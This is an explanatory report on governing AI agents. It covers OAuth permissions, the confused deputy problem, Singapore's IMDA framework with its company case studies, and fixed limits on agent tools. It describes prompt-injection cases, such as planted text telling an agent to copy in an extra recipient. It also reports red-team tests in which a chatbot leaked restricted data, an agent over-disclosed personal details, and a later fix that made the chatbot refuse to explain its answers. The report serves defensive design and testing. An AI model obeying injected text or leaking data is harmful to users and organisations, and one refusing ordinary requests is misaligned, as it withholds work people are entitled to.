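# Governing AI agents: bounding risk, assigning accountability and authenticating permissions

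## What AI agents are and how software grants them permissions

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps to reach a goal. For example, an agent can find an incorrect invoice, correct it in the accounts database and email the customer, whereas a chatbot explains how to correct it. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer enquiries and do routine office work. Each action goes through other software, such as a mail server or a bank's payment system, and that software must accept or refuse the request. The rules for doing so are older than agents, and engineers wrote most of them for human users and for programs whose behaviour was fixed in code.

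### The parts of an agent

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, but most descriptions include the same parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, places a language model at the core, where it interprets requests and makes plans. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for example by writing to a file or making a payment.

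The model can reach a database only through the surrounding software. It outputs a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, and the result comes back as more text, which the model uses to determine the next step. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A "computer use" agent has a browser and a desktop as its main tool, so it can do nearly anything a person could do by clicking and typing.

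Two properties determine how much an AI agent can do unsupervised. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which is set by its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal. An agent can have much of one and little of the other, as IMDA illustrates with software engineering agents. One agent can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. Another can search and read any file it chooses while diagnosing a fault, but cannot write to files or reach outside systems, so it has considerable autonomy in a small action-space. In IMDA's risk assessment, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, and its autonomy affects how likely a failure is.

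Permissions limit the actions an agent can take but do not reduce its autonomy, so an agent with a single permission may still use it at a time, or for a purpose, that nobody foresaw.

### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party may do. The distinction was already standard in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined the two terms separately. One of its examples is an airline's booking system. A reservations clerk may make bookings, and may cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might not let the reservations clerk print it, so that any police request for the list reaches the right manager. Checking which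 clerk is asking is authentication, and deciding whether he may have the list is authorisation.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should run with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or attack can cause. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when a privilege has been misused.

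Describing what an agent is allowed to do takes a few more terms, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines. A permission covers one specific operation, such as reading a file. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Having a tool is separate from all three. For example, an agent may be able to call a mail program but have no authority to write to a particular person.

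### An ordinary OAuth grant

On the web, users usually give a program limited access to their account on another service through OAuth, a standard that doesn't require them to share their password. Before OAuth, users often did share it. The program then had full access to the account, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it.

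*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains the alternative with the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The grant works as follows.

1. The printing service sends her browser to an authorisation server, which the photo site trusts. The request carries the printing service's identifier and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission attached to a credential, here something like "read photos".
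2. The authorisation server authenticates the user and asks whether she agrees. Her password goes to this server and never to the printing service.
3. If she consents, the server sends her browser back to the printing service with a code. The code works once, and the standard recommends a lifetime of at most ten minutes.
4. The printing service authenticates itself to the authorisation server, hands in the code and receives an access token, a digital credential that stands for particular scopes and a particular lifetime (an hour, in the standard's own example).
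5. The printing service presents the token to the photo site. The site checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and sends the photos.

Scopes are short strings of text from a list that the authorisation server defines, so a program can request only permissions on that list. The server may grant fewer than the program requests. When the token expires, the program can often obtain a new one without asking the user again, but only with the same scopes or narrower ones. An agent that needs another permission halfway through a job therefore has to make a new authorisation request.

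Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the receiving service therefore cannot distinguish one action within a scope from another. For example, a transfer the user asked for arrives with the same token as one she would have forbidden.

### What the design takes for granted

The ordinary OAuth grant assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program is calling one service. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes OAuth as built for a single hop, whereas an agent may call several services in one task and pass work to other agents long after the user has left. The paper slightly overstates the problem of the absent user. Programs using OAuth have always been able to keep working without the user by renewing their tokens, and the standard has a separate procedure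 for programs that act on their own behalf, though an absent user cannot consent to anything new.

The program also acts for one person at a time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries, but some people in the channel are not. Because the agent uses the officer's permissions, it can disclose salaries to the whole channel without exceeding its scope.

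The assumption that agents strain most is that software will behave predictably. A user can sensibly agree to "read photos" because she knows what a printing service does with photos, and its code will do much the same tomorrow. In its analysis of how agents receive authority, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that an agent's behaviour is not fully specified in advance. MCP requires OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the standard that better protects the exchange of tokens, but according to *Overlaying Governance* it leaves the meaning of scopes and delegation unchanged.

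### Acting for someone else

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a later addition to the OAuth standard, defines two ways a program can act for a user, delegation and impersonation. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and receives part of the user's authority, and a token can name both parties. In impersonation, the program acts as the user within some set of rights, and the service it contacts cannot tell it from the user.

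Otsuka and colleagues argue that plain OAuth pushes agents towards impersonation, because the easiest approach is for the agent to replay the user's token. The figures they cite suggest that few organisations do better: 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them inherit a person's credentials. When something goes wrong with shared keys or inherited credentials, the log shows a key or a user, and somebody has to work out whether an agent caused it.

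Even a program with its own identity and valid permissions can do harm on another's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable form, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were stored in the compiler's directory, and one user gave the billing file's name. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to the file because it had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

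No check failed, since the operating system had the right program and the licence was genuine. Hardy blamed the fault on the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate authority in this way is a confused deputy. Tymshare's engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a credential that both names a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler such a credential for the debugging output, and could give only credentials he already held.

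People usually manipulate agents through prompt injection, which means putting text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. The text can be in a web page, a bug report, documentation or a tool's output. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for securing agents' credentials, assumes that anyone who controls such text can steer the agent's tool calls. Zhou and Zhang observe that conventional software fixes the sequence of operations in code and keeps it apart from untrusted data. The attack works because an agent composes its sequence as it goes, from a context that mixes instructions and data. This also makes Hardy's remedy harder to apply, since it needs a program that can keep its user's wishes separate from everyone else's.

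### The report assistant

Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with a small office task. A user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records, have another agent review it, and send the summary to one partner, Alice. Each step needs its own permission. The right to read a record, for instance, does not include the right to send it anywhere.

| Step | Permission needed | What may be unknown at the start |
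|---|---|---|
| Gather material | Read the approved records | Which records matter; some come to light only through others |
| Analyse it | Process the records locally, or disclose them to a hosted service | Which method the assistant will choose |
| Get a review | Share the draft with the reviewing agent | What the draft will contain |
| Deliver | Send the approved summary to Alice | The summary's text, whether the review will clear it, and Alice's current address |

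The analysis step shows why least privilege alone does not determine which permissions to grant. Suppose the assistant could do the work on the company's own machines, but plans to send a larger set of records to an outside service. The plan requires permission to disclose those records, even though the task does not. An administrator who grants that permission in advance, in case it proves useful, exposes records unnecessarily, but withholding it may leave the assistant stuck if local processing is inadequate. The answers the assistant receives can also become outdated. Alice may change her address, or the reviewer may withdraw approval while the message waits in a queue.

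Limiting the recipient to Alice is a different problem, because everyone knows the restriction from the outset but it is hard to write down. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that records the restriction correctly but then issues the assistant a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to anyone. If a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob, the credential's scope does not prevent the assistant from doing so. A permission to "send mail" covers both using a company directory's address for Alice, which helps the assistant do what the user allowed, and following the line about Bob, which is a request for new authority.

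Sharma and colleagues found the same gap in payments. They simulated calls that kept the permitted type of action, such as a transfer, but changed the amount or the recipient, and every such call passed a scope-based check. More detailed scopes, such as one for $100 to Bob or one for mail to Alice, could in principle help with some of these cases. Sharma and colleagues reply that the combinations of amounts and recipients soon become unmanageable, and that some values are not yet available when the user consents. For example, a scope fixed in advance cannot specify "a quarter of my balance" as a sum if the balance still has to be looked up at another bank. The second objection seems stronger, because an administrator can add a scope for mail to Alice but cannot list in advance which records the assistant will turn out to need.

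IMDA acknowledges that scopes are static, while permissions may need to change with context, risk and the task. Before the report assistant starts work, it may not be possible to choose scopes that are wide enough for it to finish the report but narrow enough to keep the summary from Bob.

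## What governance frameworks ask of organisations that deploy agents

An organisation that cannot choose perfect scopes in advance still has to decide whether to use an agent and how to contain it. Governments and industry bodies have published advice on both decisions. Some of the most detailed is in Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA wrote for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

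Singapore launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The revision added risks from several agents interacting, advice on reviewing changes to an agent, and case studies from companies and public bodies. The case studies make the advice much easier to picture, but they describe the organisations' own deployments and seldom give figures on errors.

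### The four dimensions

IMDA groups its advice into four dimensions.

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The organisation decides whether an agent suits the job, and limits what the agent can reach.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. It allocates responsibility among its own teams and its suppliers, and chooses which actions need a person's approval.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. Engineers build safeguards into the agent, test it, release it gradually and monitor it.
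4. Enable end-user responsibility. Users learn what the agent can do, what they must check themselves and whom to contact when it malfunctions.

The dimensions are in roughly chronological order, but IMDA expects organisations to return to earlier ones when they learn something new. For example, if monitoring shows that the report assistant keeps trying to mail people other than Alice, the organisation should reassess the risk and might remove the mail tool or require a person to approve each message.

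The dimensions also depend on one another, as IMDA's case study of OpenClaw illustrates. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant used through chat applications such as Telegram, and it came with few security controls. To bound the risks, IMDA advises against using it as it stands with sensitive data or payments, and prefers several narrow agents to a single all-powerful one. Human approval belongs to the second dimension, but IMDA wants engineers to enforce it through the system, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Before deployment, testers should attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. Staff also need training, because a careless user can undo many of these protections.

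### Judging the risk of a use

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. It lists risk factors, without claiming the list is complete, and gives an example of lower and higher risk for each.

| Factor | What it raises | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
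| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Writing to it, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| External systems | Both | Internal or sandboxed tools | The open web and other companies' services |
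| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | An in-house agent with full visibility | A vendor's agent with little transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

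External systems appear under both headings. They can make a failure worse, because an agent that sends data to another company can leak it, and more likely, because an agent that reads the web may encounter a prompt injection.

The report assistant would rate as lower risk on some of these factors, since it reads only approved records and its task is fairly ordinary. Its mail tool raises the risk, because nobody can recall a summary sent to the wrong person. IMDA gives no weights for combining the factors, so the organisation has to judge how much the tool matters.

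IMDA recommends making the judgement more rigorous through threat modelling, in which security staff work out the steps an attacker might take. One method it mentions is taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. For the report assistant, this would mean starting with the line in the retrieved document about copying in Bob and following it through the assistant's context to the mail tool. The organisation would then know where a limit is needed. It might also conclude that ordinary software with fixed steps would do the job more safely, and IMDA accepts that agents do not suit every use.

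### Setting limits and accepting what remains

Once an organisation has chosen a use for an agent, IMDA recommends limiting the agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. Limits on tools apply least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access it needs. For example, a coding assistant with curated access to current software documentation may not need a general web search. To limit autonomy, the organisation can write a standard operating procedure for the agent to follow, so that it does not plan every step itself. To limit the area of impact if something goes wrong, the organisation can take measures such as running code in a closed environment with little network access and preparing a way to take the agent offline.

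Bank of Singapore, a private bank, tightly limited its agents' autonomy. The agents read documents such as tax submissions and company reports, and draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth. According to IMDA's case study, each agent does a narrow job, such as extraction or checking, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People make the decisions about the customer. The pharmaceutical company MSD instead limited agents' area of impact. By default, agents inside a vendor's software may act only within that vendor's products, because vendors may not have fully tested what their agents do across platforms.

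IMDA prefers limits that work the same way every time. An access control blocks a forbidden tool call regardless of the model's output, whereas a prompt forbidding the tool works only if the model follows it. If an organisation has to rely on a weaker limit, it should add monitoring or human review.

Some risk always remains, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate, without setting a threshold. Two companies could therefore assess the same agent, reach opposite decisions and both have followed the framework. This flexibility makes sense for guidance that covers everything from meeting summaries to payroll, but outsiders can infer little about how much risk a company has accepted from its claim to follow the framework.

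### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a company based in Singapore that automates office work, turned this kind of assessment into working rules. It replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every internal IT request, determines how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before launch, as IMDA reports, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

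- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can someone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores placed each type of ticket in one of three tiers, which determine how much the agent may do alone.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and close the ticket without an engineer |
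| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

The third question is a useful addition to IMDA's own factors. An approval step offers little protection if the reviewer cannot realistically understand what the agent proposes, so a company should check that the reviewer can before relying on that step.

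Tier 1 tickets need the most scrutiny because no engineer checks them beforehand. Dayos classes all of them as reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but cannot undo what somebody read in the meantime. The user's confirmation doesn't help much, because a person making a dishonest request would also confirm it.

Every two weeks, a reviewer at Dayos audits a sample of Tier 1 tickets using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores. This will probably catch some mistakes, but IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately explain what it did, so the reviewer would also need a record of the agent's actions. The case study gives no error rates for any tier.

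The tiers also set the agent's autonomy by type of ticket, before anyone has seen the particular request. Requests for access to the payroll database and to a meeting-room calendar are both "access requests", so they would get the same treatment unless Dayos scored them separately. Dayos plans to revise the tiers over time and will reconsider some Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in practice.

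### Controls at the design stage

IMDA suggests design-stage controls for each part of an agent. Engineers can have the agent summarise its understanding of the task and ask for clarification before it starts. They can make tools accept only strict input formats, and withhold write access to sensitive tables unless the task requires it. For outside connections, IMDA recommends a list of trusted MCP servers and a sandbox, a closed environment in which code cannot affect other systems. Agents that work together should exchange structured messages, since unintended instructions pass between agents more easily in free text.

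Harmful content takes too many forms for fixed rules to describe, and IMDA accepts that a model may detect it better. IMDA also recommends controls that operate while the agent runs, such as a limit on how often the agent may call a tool.

The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has some of the strictest controls among IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access, which expense claims are eligible and the maximum combined bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential does not allow. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent receives only reference numbers and has no sensitive data to leak.

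This credential is far more precise than a scope such as "make payments", but it still fixes the agent's authority before the run begins. That suits payroll, because the company already knows its employees and expense rules. The report assistant's user doesn't know in advance which records will matter.

### Testing before release

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and handles errors. Testers should examine the whole sequence of steps as well as the final output. They should also repeat each test, because an agent can respond differently to the same input and a rare failure may do serious harm. Where several agents work together, testers should test them as a group as well as individually.

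Google and three Singapore agencies ran such tests on computer use agents. In one, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and, in a significant number of cases, included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. In another test, which simulated a malicious chatbot, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when told to. IMDA mentions lists of permitted websites as one remedy. Such a list would help with the second failure but not the first, because the agent was supposed to complete the form in which it disclosed too much.

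Other testers checked whether an agent respects its users' different permissions. The consultancy Knovel used seven user accounts across four areas of the business to test an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those users could not see. For example, a user from the property side would ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to authorised users to find leaks.

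### Gradual rollout at GovTech

Tests cannot reproduce every situation an agent will encounter in use, so IMDA recommends releasing agents in stages. An organisation can at first limit an agent to experienced users, to a few trusted tools, or to systems where a failure would matter less. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, used all three restrictions when it introduced coding agents.

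GovTech made Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot available in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. The agents could plan and carry out work in a developer's own environment, but GovTech did not let them connect to MCP servers.

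During the first phase, GovTech prepared for a wider release by setting up central logging and monitoring, trying out a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox, and having testers attack the safeguards. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, and later to outside vendors and contractors. It also planned to add MCP connections gradually, starting with the design tool Figma.

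Most of the lessons GovTech reported are about inconvenience. Users had to approve too many routine commands, so GovTech let them choose sandboxes where the agent could run some commands without asking. It also dropped a complicated local set-up that had put developers off. These changes matter for safety because people who find a control tiresome tend to approve requests without reading them or look for a way around it. The case study doesn't report how often the agents caused problems, so it suggests that phased rollout is workable but doesn't measure how much it helps.

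GovTech's agents gained permissions over months, as administrators became more confident in the controls, but their permissions could stay the same during any one task. Gradual rollout therefore does not solve the report assistant's problem, because the permissions it needs become clear only halfway through a task.

### Monitoring and change review

IMDA recommends that organisations log each step of an agent's work after release and decide beforehand what should trigger an alert, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many calls to the same tool in a short time. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. Because agents act at machine speed and produce far more log entries than people can read, IMDA suggests using statistical methods and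 other agents to find the unusual ones.

Organisations also need a process for reviewing changes, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. IMDA proposes a light review for minor changes, such as a reworded prompt, and a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment. New regulations or a shift in how the business uses the agent can also trigger a review.

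### Two gaps in agent identity

IMDA describes two gaps in identity management for agents, one in authorisation and one in authentication. The first is the mismatch, noted earlier, between "pre-defined, static scopes" and an agent's changing needs. The second is that authentication systems are typically designed for "a single, unique individual", so they work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates further agents and passes work to them.

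IMDA says that solutions are "being developed" and gives examples for both gaps. Some companies are extending their internal identity systems to agents, and others are working on decentralised identity and dynamic access control. Until these mature, IMDA recommends separate interim practices for identification and authorisation.

Each agent should have its own identity, which other parties can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. A central system should issue and track all identities, so the organisation knows which agents it has and can remove those it no longer needs.

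IMDA recommends permissions that follow least privilege, expire after a set time or session, and cannot be transferred to another party. An agent that needs more access should have an explicit way to request it. Permissions may depend on the agent's role or task, or the user may set them dynamically. As a rule of thumb, users should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the organisation should record what authority they delegate.

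IMDA does not suggest that better authentication would close both gaps. If the report assistant had its own verified identity, the mail service could identify the assistant, rather than its user, as the sender of the summary to Bob, and the log would be more useful afterwards. But if the assistant's permission covered mail in general, the service would still deliver the message.

The interim practices for authorisation reduce the problem but do not remove it. Short-lived permissions leave less time for misuse, and a way to request more permissions lets an organisation start with narrow ones. Somebody still has to decide each request, and IMDA gives no method for working out what a task requires as it develops. The rule of thumb about users' own authority also has a gap. The finance chief's agent in the OpenID Foundation's example would satisfy the rule even while disclosing salaries to a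 shared channel, because the finance chief is allowed to see them.

### How other frameworks divide the duties

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) was an early attempt to divide responsibility for agents among the developer of the model, the deployer of the system and the user. Its proposed practices included limiting the actions an agent can take, requiring approval for some of them and keeping the ability to shut the agent down.

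Singapore's framework shares those ideas, but IMDA also recognises the companies between the model's developer and the deployer that provide platforms, tools and finished applications. The deployer remains accountable for what its agents do, and should use contracts with suppliers to cover matters such as security and data protection. If a supplier reveals too little about its agent, the deployer should restrict how it uses the agent or find an alternative. IMDA also gives example duties for the deployer's leaders, product teams, security teams and users. The framework does not determine legal liability, which depends on binding law.

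The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper mainly for organisations adopting agents, compares an agent to a new employee. Employees earn permissions by performing well, and an organisation can likewise expand an agent's autonomy once the agent has proved reliable in tests and under supervision. IMDA took its distinction between action-space and autonomy partly from this paper, so the two frameworks agree on many points. *AI Agents in Action* also stresses that autonomy and authority are design choices. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner needs little authority, whereas a personal assistant that can reach several systems and act for its user needs much closer scrutiny.

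A sequel, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), is more specific about who does what. It proposes a written authorisation for each deployment, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile records the agent's purpose, its permitted and prohibited actions, the evidence for releasing it and the people who approved it. One named person supervises the live agent, and another accepts the risk. An agent that works in two different workflows may need two profiles, and any increase in its authority requires new evidence and new approval.

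The World Economic Forum's version should make it easier than IMDA's to find the person responsible for a particular decision, because IMDA assigns duties mostly by team. The Forum's version also requires more paperwork, although organisations can adjust the detail to the risk. The Forum adds a rule that when one agent calls another, the second may use only the permissions that both hold. IMDA says authorisations should generally be non-transferable, but doesn't explain how an agent should share work with another that needs some of the same access.

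National cyber agencies are more cautious. On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), groups its recommendations by stage and assigns them to the developers, vendors and operators of agents. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

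Limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is stricter than IMDA's advice, which lets an organisation accept any residual risk it considers tolerable. IMDA's framework includes Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of good practice, though payroll is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are not entirely consistent about the limit, since they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks should rarely attempt. The limit may be temporary, because their conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

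The joint guidance also differs over who decides when a person must approve an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators to make that decision, never the agent. Dayos partly meets this standard, because its staff assigned each type of ticket to a tier. But if the agent decides each new ticket's type, it could misclassify a Tier 2 problem and let it through without an engineer's approval.

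| Guidance | Who has the duties | How an agent's authority changes | Which uses are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | The deployer, through its teams and its contracts with suppliers | By explicit request, by the user's choice or after a review | Those whose residual risk the organisation can tolerate |
| World Economic Forum | Named owners for each deployment | After new evidence and approval | Those the named owners approve for their level of risk |
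| Australian Signals Directorate | Developers, vendors and operators, by stage | Within a task, with extra rights ending when the sub-task does | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

The frameworks differ most on static permissions. IMDA treats dynamic access control as something the industry is still developing, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an organisation should have it before introducing agents. They want privileges to be limited to each sub-task and to expire when it ends, and they want a central service to check identity and authorisation at every request. To show why, they describe a customer support agent that receives broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions because nothing checks its permissions again.

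Checking permissions at every request would stop an agent from using one that has expired or been withdrawn. To also keep the report assistant's summary from Bob, the central service would need a record that this user had approved only Alice for this task.

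## The case for limits fixed in advance

The most direct way to keep the report assistant's summary from Bob is to give the assistant a mail tool that can send only to Alice. An administrator sets that limit before the assistant starts, and nothing the assistant reads afterwards can change it. Nobody has to guess what the user would want in an unforeseen situation. But fixed limits also block some actions the user would have approved.

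### Why fixed limits are easier to trust

A reviewer can inspect a fixed limit before deployment. A list of tools and permissions is finite, so the reviewer can work out the worst an agent could do with it, whereas testers can only sample a language model's behaviour. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluators should examine the unauthorised effects a system leaves possible, as well as what the agent did in a test. For example, if an agent's mail tool can send only to Alice, the agent cannot email Bob, no matter how few tests anyone has run.

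A fixed limit also applies every time. IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt, noting that different users tend to write them differently, while an organisation can define a control in the system once and enforce it for everyone. Likewise, when steps must happen in a certain order, IMDA considers building that order into the workflow more robust than asking the agent to follow it.

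Above all, a limit enforced by other software still holds when someone manipulates the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why instructions are a much weaker barrier. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Engineers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Hidden text in a CV can therefore affect a recruiter's model in the same way as the recruiter's own instructions. David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

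Filters that try to recognise malicious text don't offer the same assurance. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks isn't good enough for security, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. A mail server that checks the recipient against a list is immune to clever wording because it never interprets the text.

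### The main forms

Fixed limits take several forms, and each leaves something open.

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | Every action that needs the tool | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Read-only access | Changing or deleting records | Disclosing what the agent has read |
| Sandbox | Effects on systems outside it | Misuse of any connection it allows |
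| Set procedure | Skipping or reordering steps | Mistakes within a step |
| Separate agents with narrow roles | One agent holding every permission | Harmful text passing between agents |

Tallam and Miller (2025) write in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email.

An organisation can divide work between narrow agents along boundaries it already has. IMDA suggests, for example, separating the IT helpdesk from the human resources service. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company among IMDA's case studies, divides its agents by audience. Its 26 internal agents have access to as much company information as possible, while Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions, has a separate memory containing only selected information, so it can't disclose documents it never received.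 However, the internal agents select that information, so a model's judgement still determines what is withheld from Howard. Stability's employees also vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them.

Fixed limits can also prevent ordinary mistakes. Cyber Sierra, which makes compliance software, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The agent gave inaccurate answers when its document store contained expired policies. IMDA reports that the team responded by recording each document's version and expiry date, so that the system would supply only current ones, rather than by telling the agent to ignore old documents.

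### Two companies that limited their agents

The source-of-wealth system at Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the banking group OCBC, combines a set procedure with narrow roles. Its agents draft memos but can't make decisions about customers. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents assess income and financial documents.

If someone submitted a dividend statement containing a hidden instruction to accept the customer, the agents couldn't carry it out directly because they have no power to accept anyone. The instruction could still distort the memo, and the bank would have to rely on a reviewer to notice. Such tight limits are probably practical because the job follows much the same steps for every customer. IMDA's case study describes how the bank limited its agents but gives no error rates, so readers can't judge from it how accurate the memos are.

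MSD, which has 75,000 employees, faces a more varied problem because many of its software suppliers now include agents in their products. It requires vendors' agents to stay within their own platforms, so an agent in a sales application couldn't copy a customer record into another company's document store. With this rule, MSD doesn't have to predict every interaction between products, but it gives up useful work that crosses them unless it approves an exception. The rule also does little to stop an agent from emailing confidential files if the files and the mail system are on the same platform. MSD is also building a control that checks policy while its most autonomous agents run, and it won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that control is in place.

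### What Knovel found at City Developments

City Developments, the property company whose agent Knovel tested, allowed users of its management chatbot to see data from an area of the business only if their role covered it. The chatbot was designed to refuse other requests before retrieving anything. IMDA reports that Knovel's testers asked indirect questions across the seven accounts and four business areas, and also gave the chatbot partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

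The chatbot generally resisted direct attempts to get restricted data. It also refused an indirect question at the start of a conversation, but it answered the same question when testers asked several legitimate ones first. In some cases it confirmed or corrected restricted information instead of refusing to discuss it.

A database that checked the user's account at every query would have refused regardless of the earlier conversation. City Developments had an agent work out what each question was about and check the user's role, so the rule probably held only if the agent interpreted the question correctly. An organisation may therefore think it has a fixed limit when the limit depends on a model's interpretation.

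City Developments fixed the fault, and Knovel confirmed the fix by testing again. The fix also made the chatbot too restrictive. It began refusing to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had previously explained them well. Without the second round of tests, City Developments might not have noticed this before launch.

### When safe permissions combine

The main objection to fixed limits is that permissions that are safe separately can be harmful together. An agent can't leak private files if it can only read them or only send messages, but with both permissions it can read a file in one step and email it to a stranger in a later one. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, point out that lists of permitted commands and requests for approval give no strong guarantee against this, since the rules may permit each step individually. Reviewing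 combinations is also much more work than reviewing single permissions. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, and some leaks need three or more permissions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple way to exclude the most dangerous combination. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

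- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

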